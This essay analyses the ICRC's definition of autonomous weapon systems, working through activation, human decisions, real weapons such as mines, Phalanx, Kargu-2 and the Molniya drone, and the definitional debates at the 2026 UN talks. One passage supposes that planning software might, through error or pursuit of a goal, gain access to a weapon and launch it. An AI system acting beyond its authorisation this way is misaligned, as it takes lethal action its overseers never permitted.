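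The ICRC can best address this case with the safeguard in its 2024 submission, under which human inputs count as intervention only if they materially affect target selection or engagement. But "materially" can be read in two ways. On the first reading, pressing the button always has a material effect, because the gun cannot fire otherwise. On the second, it has a material effect only if the operator's judgement could change the outcome. The first reading is easy to apply, but it lets a manufacturer take a weapon out of the definition by adding an operator who agrees with everything. The second is closer to the safeguard's purpose, since the ICRC meant to exclude inputs that make no real difference to what the weapon does, but it requires evidence about how people behave, which inspectors cannot get by examining the gun.

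To find out whether operators would refuse a bad recommendation, an armed force could mix false targets into exercises without warning. If operators approve the false targets as readily as the real ones, they are not deciding anything, and it would be reasonable to treat the weapon as autonomous. Fast approvals alone are poor evidence of this, because an operator on a warship may need only two seconds to recognise a missile approaching over open sea. A record without refusals is also weak evidence, since the software may have made no mistakes. The ICRC has not proposed testing operators this way, and doing so would mean that a weapon's classification could change with its crew's training and workload. That is inconvenient for a treaty, but the ICRC already accepts that a change of doctrine can make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous.

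### Why the definition mentions activation

Activation never takes a weapon out of the definition, but mentioning it helps readers picture these weapons accurately. People activate all the weapons that the ICRC gives as examples, from mines to missile-defence guns, and a reader who knows this is less likely to imagine a robot that starts fighting on its own initiative. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), an explainer for general readers, opens with a human activating a weapon before turning to what the machine does. But people also set rifles and torpedoes in motion, so activation does not distinguish autonomous weapons from others. It only marks the moment after which one should look for a human decision about the particular target.

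A definition of autonomous weapon systems has to leave room for human activation, but it does not have to mention it. Engineers build every weapon, soldiers deploy it and somebody switches it on, so if a definition allowed no human role, it would cover almost nothing, and a state could exempt its whole arsenal. Some states have proposed definitions that come close to this. Mentioning activation is one way to prevent such a reading, but other wording can also prevent it. In its December 2025 draft, the Group of Governmental Experts described the weapons without mentioning activation, and required only that no human operator intervene "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging a target. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, also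 leaves activation out, and defines the weapons as selecting and engaging targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". Both descriptions still cover a Harpy that a crew has launched.

A legal reason best explains why the ICRC's wording mentions activation. The ICRC points out that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law of war works only through what people decide and do. Once an autonomous weapon is active, it can strike without a person first assessing that strike. The ICRC concludes that people must make the necessary assessments before activation, and its wording directs attention to the people who can still make them.

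This is a strong reason for a body that aims to make armed forces obey the law. It is a weaker reason for including activation in a definition, because the law would bind the officer who launches a Harpy even if no definition mentioned that officer. Defining autonomous weapons as only those a person activates could also let an armed force keep a weapon outside new rules on autonomous weapons by having a machine activate it.

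### A decision "always made by a human"

The ICRC states the human role most clearly in the same 2025 paper, where it objects to saying that these weapons make a "decision". According to the ICRC, a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

The part about launching is convincing as a description of current practice, but the word "always" is harder to defend. In 2021 the ICRC warned that a remote-controlled weapon might begin to apply force autonomously because of a malfunction or deliberate hacking. A hacker has at least made a decision, though not as the weapon's authorised user, but in a malfunction nobody has decided to launch anything. The ICRC presumably did not have accidents in mind, and its sentence makes better sense as a claim about deliberate attacks and who must answer for them.

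The claim that the decision is always human is harder to apply to carrying out the attack. An officer who sends a Harpy over a valley has decided to attack radars there, but has not chosen the one it strikes. The claim also seems to conflict with the ICRC's own 2021 statement that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with sensor, software and machine processes.

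The two statements are compatible if they concern different kinds of decision. The officer makes a general decision to use force against anything in a given area that fits a given description. With an ordinary weapon, somebody would also make a particular decision to strike this radar now, but with the Harpy nobody does. The software instead produces a result that the ICRC refuses to call a decision. On this reading, which goes beyond what the ICRC has written, its 2025 statement is true of the general decision, and its 2021 warning is about the absence of the particular one. Whether the general decision is enough to make a person morally responsible for each death is a separate question.

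People can easily miss this difference in public debate. The 2025 sentence supports only the claim that humans decide to use the weapons, but a defence ministry could quote it as proof that humans decide on every strike its weapons carry out.

### Old activations and shared ones

Armed forces have placed sentry guns along some borders and around military bases. According to the ICRC, these guns can pick out human targets by themselves, but as far as it knew in 2021, a person still had to authorise each use of force by remote control. This requirement keeps the guns outside the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapon systems. Developers had already offered versions that could fire without authorisation.

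An officer could switch one of these guns to autonomous mode and it could stay on for six years, while the officer retires, the border moves and a village grows up nearby. The gun would still be an autonomous weapon, because nothing in the definition makes an activation expire, but the officer's decision would rest on facts that are no longer true. The current commander, who knows the gun is on and could turn it off, would have more influence over what it does than the officer who activated it. In the ICRC's terms, the commander would at most be supervising the gun, although leaving it on is also a choice.

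If the power fails in the fourth year and a technician restarts the gun in autonomous mode, that restart is an activation in the ICRC's sense, because the gun could not strike before it and can strike afterwards without further human action. The technician may have considered only the power supply. Someone can therefore activate a weapon without making any of the choices that usually belong to activation, and an investigator who looked only for the last person to switch the gun on would identify the wrong person.

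Several people often share those choices, even in normal operation. A staff officer may draw the search area, specialists may load the signal library, a commander may approve the mission, and a crew may press the launch button at a scheduled time. The ICRC's definition does not require a single activator, so dividing the work does not change whether the weapon is autonomous. But it complicates the ICRC's claim that "the user" does not know the specific target, because each of these people knows something different about what the weapon might hit. The sensible approach is to consider them all together. A person has chosen the target if any of them chose a particular radar and the weapon can strike only that radar. Their combined knowledge does not amount to a choice if none of them made one.

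The more practical danger is that each person assumes someone else has checked whether civilians are nearby. The December 2025 draft from the UN talks addresses this by calling for a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, but that would help only if everyone in the chain knows who is making that assessment.

### When a machine activates the weapon

In many cases where a machine seems to activate a weapon, a person has already activated it. Suppose soldiers install a gun that stays dormant to save power until a sensor in the ground detects a heavy vehicle and switches it on. If the gun and sensor count as a single weapon system, the soldiers activated it when they left it in a state where a passing vehicle could cause a strike with no further human act. The sensor's signal is then only the first step in selecting a target.

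The same reasoning applies to larger networks. The ICRC anticipated that software that identifies and selects targets might trigger separate weapons. In such a network, activation is the human act after which a strike can happen without further human action. A commander who connects the software to a missile battery and allows the software to fire it has therefore activated the network, even if the software does not use the battery until the following week.

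It could happen that no person activated the weapon. Software that an armed force had authorised only to plan operations might, through an error or while pursuing some goal, gain access to a weapon and launch it. People would have built the software and the weapon, but nobody would have set them to strike without further human involvement. Would the weapon then be autonomous in the ICRC's sense?

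The ICRC's definition may not cover a weapon that no human activates. That depends on whether "activation by a human" is a condition of the definition or a description of how people use these weapons today. The strongest evidence that it is a condition is the 2025 paper, in which the ICRC explains that "without human intervention" means "after initial activation by a human". A strict reader could conclude that the phrase does not apply without a human activator. The word "further" in the 2026 summary also supports this reading.

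There is better evidence that the ICRC's definition also covers weapons activated by software. In the treaty definition that the ICRC proposed in 2024, the weapon acts without the need for human intervention "after activation". The words "by a human" appear only in the explanatory notes, as part of a suggested further definition. The ICRC also wrote in 2019 that software systems could directly activate a weapon, "making it autonomous", which would make no sense if only a human could activate an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's purposes support this reading as well. It worries about people losing control over who or what a weapon strikes, and they have lost more control when software launches the weapon than when an officer does. A definition limited to human activation would therefore leave out the more dangerous case.

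Human activation is therefore better understood as a description of practice and a demand that people continue to make this decision. The ICRC has not said this, and the wording of its 2025 paper leaves room for the opposite view. Treaty drafters could remove the doubt by using "after activation" in the definition, as the ICRC did in 2024, and requiring in a separate rule that a person make the decision to activate. A weapon that a machine activated would then still be an autonomous weapon, and the armed force that allowed this would have broken the rule.

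## The definition tested on real weapons

Armed forces already use many weapons that fit the ICRC's definition or come close to it. Three questions help to classify them: what a person sets at activation, what is determined by the weapon afterwards, and whether the weapon therefore meets the definition.

### Mines

A soldier who buries an anti-vehicle mine chooses where it goes, and the engineers who built the fuse have already set the weight that triggers it. Once armed, the mine explodes under the first vehicle that is heavy enough. Nobody chooses which vehicle sets it off or when. An anti-personnel mine works the same way but needs only a footstep or a pull on a tripwire.

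Both are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's test, which is whether a person chooses the specific target. The ICRC calls them "rudimentary" autonomous weapons and treats booby traps the same way. It excludes command-detonated mines, which explode when a soldier sends a signal. A soldier who replaces the firing cable with a tripwire makes such a mine autonomous, even if the explosive charge is the same, because it no longer needs a person's approval to explode.

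Unlike the officer who launches a Harpy, the soldier who lays a mine on an empty road knows exactly where the strike will happen. The mine still fits the definition, and it should, because the soldier doesn't know what will be there when it explodes, which could be a tank or a bus. Planners who send a missile to fixed coordinates do know what stands there.

Sari leaves mines out because he thinks they attack without selecting targets, as he uses the word "select". He starts from Amended Protocol II, the 1996 version of the mine rules attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which defines a mine as a munition that explodes through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". He argues that such devices react to a stimulus, typically without applying criteria to distinguish targets or choosing between them.

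The claim about criteria holds for a tripwire, but it is doubtful for an anti-vehicle mine that doesn't go off under a pedestrian, because a weight threshold is a crude criterion. A sea mine that responds to the engine noise of a warship but not of a fishing boat would be even more like the Harpy, which has a library of radar signals. Sari's word "typically" allows for such mines, so his argument excludes only the simplest mines.

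The claim about comparison has a different problem, because a Harpy that meets a single radar also compares it only with its library, not with other radars. Sari still counts this as selection because the weapon searches an area and checks whether each thing it finds belongs to the category. A mine with a discriminating fuse makes the same check without searching, since its targets come to it. The two weapons do differ mechanically, but the difference has no bearing on the ICRC's concern that nobody chose the victim.

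Under Sari's criterion, a sentry gun that fired at anything that moved would not count as autonomous, because it would merely be reacting, but a gun that first checked for a rifle would. Rules based on this criterion would therefore not cover the first gun, which is the more dangerous of the two.

His point about language is stronger. Few people would say that a tripwire "selects" anyone, and the ICRC's own 2021 paraphrase, weapons that "fire themselves", describes a mine much better than "select and apply force" does. Mines easily meet the ICRC's test, and only the verb "select" in its definition is awkward.

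The United States has a different reason for leaving mines out. In a 2025 paper for the UN talks, which Sari quotes, it said that the discussions had not focused on landmines or booby traps, for which Amended Protocol II "already provides a sound legal framework". This argument concerns what a new agreement should regulate, so a government could accept it and still agree that mines are autonomous weapons. The argument has some force, because two sets of rules for one weapon can lead to disputes about which applies, and governments that agreed on rules for mines in the 1990s may not want to renegotiate them.

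The American argument rests on landmine rules that most states have found inadequate for anti-personnel mines. The ICRC traces the law back to a 1907 convention on sea mines, which required some mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. States adopted a protocol on landmines in 1980 but soon judged it insufficient, and in 1996 they amended it to add fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states still thought this was not enough for mines triggered by people, and in 1997 they agreed to ban those altogether, while anti-vehicle mines stayed lawful under restrictions. The protocol also concerns munitions placed on or near the ground. The 1907 convention covers mines at sea, but its title mentions only contact mines.

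If drafters want to leave mines out of a new treaty, an express exception for mines and booby traps that other treaties cover would do less harm than a narrow reading of "select", because it would not exempt any other weapon. The ICRC sees no need for an exception, because it wants new rules to supplement existing weapons treaties, not replace them. But the ICRC also wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and to places without civilians, and an anti-vehicle mine on an open road meets neither condition. An army that relies on such mines therefore has a practical reason to keep them out of the definition.

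The best reason to keep mines in the definition is that they provide more than a century of evidence of what can happen when people activate a weapon and walk away, far more than anything else on the ICRC's list. The ICRC reports that armed forces have used mines much less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, with "unacceptable humanitarian consequences". It also uses mine law as one of its precedents for when an attack begins.

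### Guns and interceptors that defend ships and vehicles

When a crew switches a Phalanx to automatic mode, it sets the period in which the gun may fire, and the gun's settings determine what counts as a threat. The gun then selects which missile to shoot at and when. According to Sari, it also evaluates threats before firing and checks afterwards whether it has destroyed the target. The Phalanx is an autonomous weapon system in this mode, but not in manual mode, where the crew orders each engagement.

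The ICRC says the weapons on its list either match the definition or "have modes that function in this manner". More than twenty other states have adopted the Phalanx, but that figure doesn't show how often their crews use it autonomously. The gun's evaluation of threats goes beyond detecting targets, so it also counts against the British position of 2018.

Active protection systems do a similar job for armoured vehicles. Sensors on the vehicle detect an incoming rocket or missile, and the system fires at it before it hits. The crew decides when to switch the system on and where to drive, but the system selects which projectile to intercept and when. In its automatic mode, it is therefore also an autonomous weapon.

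The ICRC describes these systems, like the ships' guns, as human-supervised, and says the user can cancel or suspend an attack when necessary. For a vehicle, that must often mean switching the system off in advance, because a rocket fired from 200 metres away at 200 metres a second leaves the crew one second to notice it, judge it and intervene. The target raises few legal doubts, since a rocket flying towards a tank is plainly a military object. The danger to people nearby is a harder problem, because a tank may be in a street with its own infantry or civilians beside it, while a warship usually has open water around it. The area in which the system might fire also moves with the vehicle.

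### Homing missiles

The ICRC's exclusion for "locking on" covers an anti-radiation missile, such as the American HARM, that a crew fires at a radar it has already identified. Missiles that lock on only after launch are harder to classify, because the crew fires towards a target it knows about but the missile's seeker finds that target in flight. The American paper of 2025, as Sari quotes it, says the operator generally fires when he or she "anticipates" that the weapon will find the intended target. Sari and the June 2026 draft from the UN talks both exclude weapons whose specific target people have determined.

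But an expectation can be wrong. Suppose a crew fires at a warship that was alone in a bay ten minutes ago, and by the time the missile arrives, that ship has left and another has come in. If the missile strikes the second ship because it matches a general profile, it hits a ship the crew did not choose. Classifying the weapon would require knowing whether its designers and crew meant it to strike a substitute. If the classification depends on how wide a search the users allow, as Sari argues, the same missile could be autonomous in one attack and not in another.

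The ICRC's 2024 treaty wording, which is based on what a weapon's design allows, would avoid that result. But under that wording, any missile that could be set to accept a whole class of targets might count as autonomous every time it was fired, even when its crew had chosen a single ship and nothing else was within range. For this kind of weapon, it makes more sense to ask whether a person chose the specific target.

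Sensor-fused munitions are easier to classify. They scan an area of ground for vehicles and attack those that match their target profile. The ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons because the user chooses the area but the munition selects which vehicle to hit, even though the search is brief and the user may have a good idea of what is there. States have already set limits on some of these munitions. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions exempts a weapon if, among other conditions, it contains fewer than ten submunitions and each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.

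### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone, built by the Turkish company STM, that dives onto a target and explodes. It became famous through two paragraphs by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of the arms embargo. The panel wrote that during an offensive the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord began in March 2020 against Khalifa Haftar's forces, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

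The panel established less than readers often assume. Its account of the offensive does not single out any strike by a Kargu-2. The word "or" leaves open which weapons struck which convoys, and "programmed to attack" describes what the weapons could do. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) refers to a "possible use" and notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. An article from The Verge, which the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook, misreads the panel when it says Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from these attacks. The panel used that phrase for the forces' Pantsir air-defence systems.

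A missing data link also does not show who chose the target. A pilot could have picked out a truck and let the drone finish the attack, or the drone could have searched for trucks by itself. "Find" suggests a search, but the panel does not say what the operators had set before launch. According to the article in the casebook, the drone can be flown by hand or steer itself with machine vision. STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). A Kargu-2 would be an autonomous weapon if it searched for its own target, but not if its pilot had chosen the target, and the panel's evidence does not show which happened in Libya.

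### Drones that finish an attack by themselves

The war in Ukraine has produced better evidence, because both sides recover and examine each other's drones. Jamming often cuts the radio link before a drone reaches its target, so engineers have added software that can complete the attack without the pilot.

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a Ukrainian drone called the Bumblebee attacking a warehouse near the village of Borysivka. A Russian drone team was thought to be hiding inside, and two other pilots had already lost ordinary drones to jamming while attacking it. The Bumblebee's navigator compared the drone's camera image with a digital map and confirmed the target, and the pilot flipped a switch that handed control to the software. The drone lost contact near the ground but still hit the warehouse wall. Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions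 by spring 2025, according to the manufacturer's documents.

People chose that warehouse, so the Bumblebee on this mission was not an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense. Neither was a Ukrainian drone that hit a Russian tank in November 2025 after losing its link, a case the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe describes in *Lethal algorithms*. Once contact was lost, nobody could call off either attack if a civilian walked into view. That is a serious loss of supervision, but a shell in flight can't be called off either, and the ICRC's definition does not depend on whether an attack can be.

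However, a drone that has locked onto a target can lose it and have to search for it again. Suppose a pilot marks a tank and smoke then hides it. The software is still carrying out the pilot's choice if it looks for that particular tank, but it has begun to select targets if it accepts any tank. Manufacturers who advertise automatic reacquisition of targets would have to explain which of these their software does before anyone could classify it.

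### Drones that search for a target

UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes a Ukrainian expert who thinks it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons because operators will remain necessary. He describes an operator who guides a drone to an area, where it searches for the target and identifies it independently. If such a drone then attacks without approval, it is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, even though it has an operator. The expert evidently uses "fully autonomous" to mean a weapon with no operator at any stage, which is a much stricter definition than the ICRC's.

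Whether Ukraine's Hornet drone is an autonomous weapon can depend on how its crew uses it. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, who says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away, and that software trained on thousands of hours of footage then directs them onto military targets "as they find them". In Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Ukrainian drone analyst says instead that the Hornet keeps in touch with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and that its target lock takes over when a steep dive breaks the connection. Both accounts could be accurate if crews sometimes choose each target and sometimes leave the choice to the software. The Hornet is an autonomous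 weapon only when they leave the choice to the software.

Russia has used the V2U loitering munition in combat since February 2025. McAuliffe reports that it can select and engage targets after launch, and that versions from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. The missing hardware shows that nobody was controlling the drone in flight, but it does not prove that the drone chose its target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes, about another Russian drone, that a machine without antennas could be following a programmed route.

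That other drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing model. On 6 July 2026 it exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Kramer (2026) reported the case for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had directed the drone towards the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Onboard software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, chose the final aim point.

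The evidence comes from one side in the war, but it is unusually direct. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone's computer had no encryption, so investigators could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that listed the kinds of object it was to attack. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks, hoping that the tanks will no longer match the objects the software was trained to detect.

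Whether the drone was autonomous in the ICRC's sense depends on what counts as its target. If the target was the petrol station, people chose it, and the software only refined the point of impact. If it was a propane tank, people chose a kind of object and a place to look, and the software picked the particular tank. Commentators disagree along similar lines. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes deaths without a human in the loop, while McAuliffe sees only "partial autonomy" because people had picked the general area.

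The ICRC's account of the trigger supports treating the drone as autonomous, because the software searched for anything that matched a general description, whereas a lock follows one object a person has marked. The case would be stronger if the drone could have switched to a tank or fuel pump outside the station, but the published findings do not establish whether it could.

The deaths are weak evidence about how machines select targets, because the drone crashed before reaching its target. It failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. That was a failure of navigation, which the ICRC's definition does not cover, and a remotely piloted drone could have crashed in the same place.

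### Software that recommends targets

Decision-support systems can do more to select targets than any weapon described so far, including the Harpy, which only matches radio signals against a list. Sari mentions Project Maven, an American programme that detects, classifies and tracks objects in drone video and satellite images, and Israel's Habsora. Before it alerts an analyst, Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone is at a particular address.

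The ICRC still places such software outside the definition because the software itself applies no force, even after someone activates it. A person receives its recommendation, then approves and orders a strike on a particular building, which a separate weapon carries out. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* accordingly lists autonomous weapons and decision-support systems as separate concerns, and warns that people may rely too heavily on the software's output.

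The exclusion is clear as long as the software and the weapon remain separate. Sari also counts Lattice, made by the American company Anduril, as decision support because it produces a picture of the battlefield. But Anduril advertises it as linking thousands of sensors and "effectors", a military term that includes weapons. Such software becomes part of an autonomous weapon system once a commander lets it fire a connected weapon without approval, or perhaps with only nominal approval.

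### Current practice

In October 2025, the ICRC summarised how armed forces use autonomous weapons. They generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. In most cases civilians are absent, or users keep them out with barriers or other measures. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC treats mines as an exception and warns that swarms, machine learning and a wider choice of targets are putting pressure on these practices.

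These practices fit the Phalanx but not the Molniya, which flew into a city to look for propane tanks in a group of about six drones that gave off no radio signals. The ICRC also says that armed forces use autonomous weapons against objects, not people. But Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has said that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, Tom's Hardware reports. McAuliffe doubts that the autonomous quadcopters Ukraine reportedly used near Bakhmut selected their targets, since reports describe them as pre-programmed. She adds that drones that recognise targets or guide themselves seem to be a small share of the millions both sides have deployed. The ICRC's summary may still describe most autonomous weapons, but governments can no longer assume it describes all of them.

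### Where the answer depends on use

The definition is easy to apply to a weapon that works in only one way. Pressure-fused mines and sensor-fused munitions are always autonomous, while missiles that can only fly to fixed coordinates and mines that need a signal from a soldier never are.

The model name alone is not enough to classify a weapon with several modes. The Phalanx changes category when its crew turns a switch. A homing missile's category can depend on how wide an area it may search, and a Hornet's on whether its crew marks a truck or sends it to find one. An inspector would need the settings and orders from the particular mission, which may mean reading code from the wreckage if a drone has destroyed itself.

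## How states and the UN talks define the same weapons

The Harpy and the Phalanx in automatic mode both meet the ICRC's definition, but some governments have used definitions that exclude one or both. The governments disagree mainly about what the human does. The US definition depends on whether an operator has to act after activation, while the Dutch definition includes the decision to deploy the weapon. Britain and China once set conditions that hardly any existing weapon could meet. All four countries joined the consensus on a common description at the UN talks in September 2026.

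### Four national definitions

The American definition comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012. It covers a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted by the Swiss university EPFL. The department reissued the directive in January 2023 and changed this test only by dropping the word "human" before "operator". Both versions expressly include weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Taddeo and Blanchard, who compared official definitions of autonomous weapons, credit the 2012 directive and a Human Rights Watch report from the same year with reviving the international debate.

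The United States explained its approach to the definition in a 2017 paper for the UN talks, *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Its officials considered existing weapons before writing the definition. They based it on whether people could rely on the weapon to select and engage targets, not on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning was. The Harpy and the Phalanx in automatic mode therefore count as autonomous weapons, as they do for the ICRC. The directive exempts mines from its rules.

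It also has a class of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which the ICRC's definition lacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), these engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected, and they include some fire-and-forget missiles. A missile fired at one identified radar clearly fits this class. The word "groups" is less clear, because an operator who sends a Harpy against "the radars in that valley" might claim to have selected a group. The same problem came up in the UN talks in 2026.

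The Netherlands gave activation a more prominent place than the ICRC does. In a 2017 paper for the UN talks, it defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, without human intervention, after a human has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it is launched. That last condition excludes a Phalanx whose crew can switch it off, along with most other supervised weapons, but includes a Harpy that its crew cannot recall. A manufacturer could take a weapon out of the definition by adding a stop button, even if no operator could press it in time.

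The British definition required much more independence from the human, who would only give the machine a general purpose. Doctrine that the Ministry of Defence published in 2011 and 2017 defined an autonomous system as one that understands higher-level intent and can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. If a commander told such a system to protect a bridge, it would presumably work out that nearby enemy radars were worth attacking. A Harpy cannot do this, because it has no information about why its crew wants radars destroyed. The ministry called weapons like the Harpy "automated".

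The British definition has some merit, because it uses "autonomous" in its usual sense of self-governing and avoids giving a new name to guns that navies have used since 1980. But it covers no weapon known to be in service, so a rule based on it would change nothing. Britain seems to have given it up. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the government for having no operational definition. In August 2026 the British delegation told the UN talks that humans exercise judgement and systems do not, according to a machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with a definition in which the machine understands what its commander wants.

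China set the strictest conditions. Its 2018 paper for the talks listed five features that a lethal autonomous weapon should have at a minimum:

- It is powerful enough to kill.
- No human intervenes in or controls any part of its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops in ways that exceed human expectations.

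A Harpy does not qualify, because it attacks only radars whose signals are in its library and does not learn. A Phalanx does not qualify, because its crew can switch it off. An anti-personnel mine comes closer than either, since it explodes under whoever steps on it, but it does not learn. A weapon with all five features would already be unlawful, because nobody could direct it at military objectives. The ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons that China said it supported in April 2018 would therefore have required it to give up very little.

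China has since changed how it uses the list. In a 2022 paper it applied the five features to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and recognised another class, "acceptable" ones, which people keep under control and can suspend at any time. In August 2026 it still wanted a limited scope, arguing that the talks should deal with emerging technologies and leave out long-standing conventional weapons that other law already regulates. But it also warned that too narrow a scope would create loopholes.

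Governments favor a strict definition when they expect every weapon it covers to be banned. The plan in the UN talks to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest gave them less reason to do so. Pakistan pointed out in the August debate that the description of these weapons does not itself prohibit or permit anything.

### "Identify"

The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, issued the first rolling text in 2024. One of the longest arguments that followed was over whether the definition should say "select and engage" or "identify, select and engage" targets. The group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December, as Sari recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

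Some supporters of the word "identify" wanted to call a weapon autonomous only if it uses autonomy in all three functions, a position Italy put to the group. On this view, a weapon is not autonomous if a person has identified its target. That is reasonable as long as "identify" means recognising the object in front of the sensor.

The people who build a target profile also identify targets, long before the weapon searches for them. A background paper the chair circulated in 2025 distinguished identification before activation from identification afterwards, such as matching a detected object to a profile. Without that distinction, a government could argue that engineers had identified the Harpy's targets when they loaded its signal library, so the Harpy was not autonomous.

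The ICRC raised this concern in September 2025, warning that "identify" could limit the class to weapons that generate their own target profiles. It proposed saying instead that the weapon scans its surroundings and matches what it finds against a profile. This wording would have been clearer because an engineer can check whether a weapon scans and matches, and those steps are hard to confuse with work people did in an office months earlier.

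The Group of Governmental Experts kept "identify", but its December draft addresses the worry by allowing people to set the parameters of the targets. "Identify" can therefore only sensibly refer to what the weapon does after activation.

South Africa later proposed "positively identify", hoping to bring certainty and reliability into the text and make it easier to hold people accountable. The change could have had the opposite effect, because a weapon that often mistook buses for tanks might not be able to identify anything positively. It would then fall outside the description, and the rules that followed would not apply to it. It is better to require autonomous weapons to be reliable than to make reliability part of their definition.

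Sari would remove "identify" and read "select" broadly enough to include it. He argues that the three verbs wrongly suggest three separate jobs, each done entirely by a person or entirely by a machine.

### "And" or "and/or"

There was also a question of whether to join the same verbs with "and" or "and/or". With "and", a weapon has to perform every function to count, whereas with "and/or" one function would be enough, and the definition would cover far more weapons. It would include a remotely piloted drone whose software recognises tanks, even if its pilot chose every target and fired every shot. It would also include a missile that steers itself to a ship chosen by the crew that launched it.

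"And" has the opposite weakness. A manufacturer could have an operator confirm that each object on a screen is a vehicle, but let the software determine which vehicles to destroy. The manufacturer could then claim that the weapon does not perform all three functions, because the operator does some of the identifying. The ICRC's 2024 safeguard about immaterial human inputs would defeat this claim, but the drafts contain no similar safeguard.

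Sari thinks the "or" versions add nothing useful, because a machine that identifies and engages targets while people make all the selection decisions is striking targets that people chose. The result is practically the same if people have positively identified the specific object before the machine selects it. His broad reading of "select" also prevents a token human contribution to identification from excluding a weapon from the definition. Both the December and the June drafts use "and", so how much they cover depends on a sensible reading of "identify" and "select".

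### "Lethal"

The group's mandate includes the word "lethal", which the ICRC's definition omits. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records the objection that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of it, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people and destroy objects. In 2025 the chair kept the word and added an explanation that it meant the capacity to cause death. Later drafts dropped the explanation but kept a sentence under which a weapon still meets the definition even if people can use it without killing anyone.

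Several governments reopened the question of lethality in the final week. Russia wanted the description to require that the weapon cause a person's death, since otherwise it would also cover cases where only infrastructure was damaged. China wanted it to cover weapons designed to kill people. The United States and India suggested adding "with lethal force", and India was willing to delete the sentence about non-lethal use in return. South Korea proposed including both the phrase and the sentence, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session on 31 August.

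Russia's version would have made the biggest change to which weapons the definition covered. It would have excluded a Harpy that destroyed an unattended radar and a Phalanx that shot down a missile, although either could kill someone in the way. Nobody could have classified such a weapon before knowing who its strike had killed. Panama replied that "lethal" has no basis in international humanitarian law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death and protects civilian objects. Switzerland and Ireland wanted to keep the compromise unchanged.

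According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record on the last evening that the description concerns what a weapon is capable of, including how it engages a target. His mention of how a weapon engages a target suggests that a phrase like "with lethal force" entered the final text. If so, the phrase narrows the description less than Russia wanted, because a weapon capable of killing still counts when it destroys an empty truck.

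### Paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 of the 2026 drafts describes these weapons. The June version, as the Lieber Institute article quotes it, covers one or more weapons combined with "functionally integrated" components that together can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Under subparagraph A, a weapon still fits the description if a person designs, programs or otherwise determines a set of potential targets or their characteristics. But it does not fit if the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

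The June wording is a draft, not the adopted text. A United Nations transcript from 3 September shows that the chair kept paragraph 25 out of the group's detailed reading that day because he might still change it. The group adopted its report by consensus the next night, after officially stopping the clock. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text that was not yet public. The UN disarmament office's meeting page (UNODA, 2026) now lists the final report. At least one phrase changed, since the chair's remarks on the last evening refer to the words "is capable of" where the June draft has "can".

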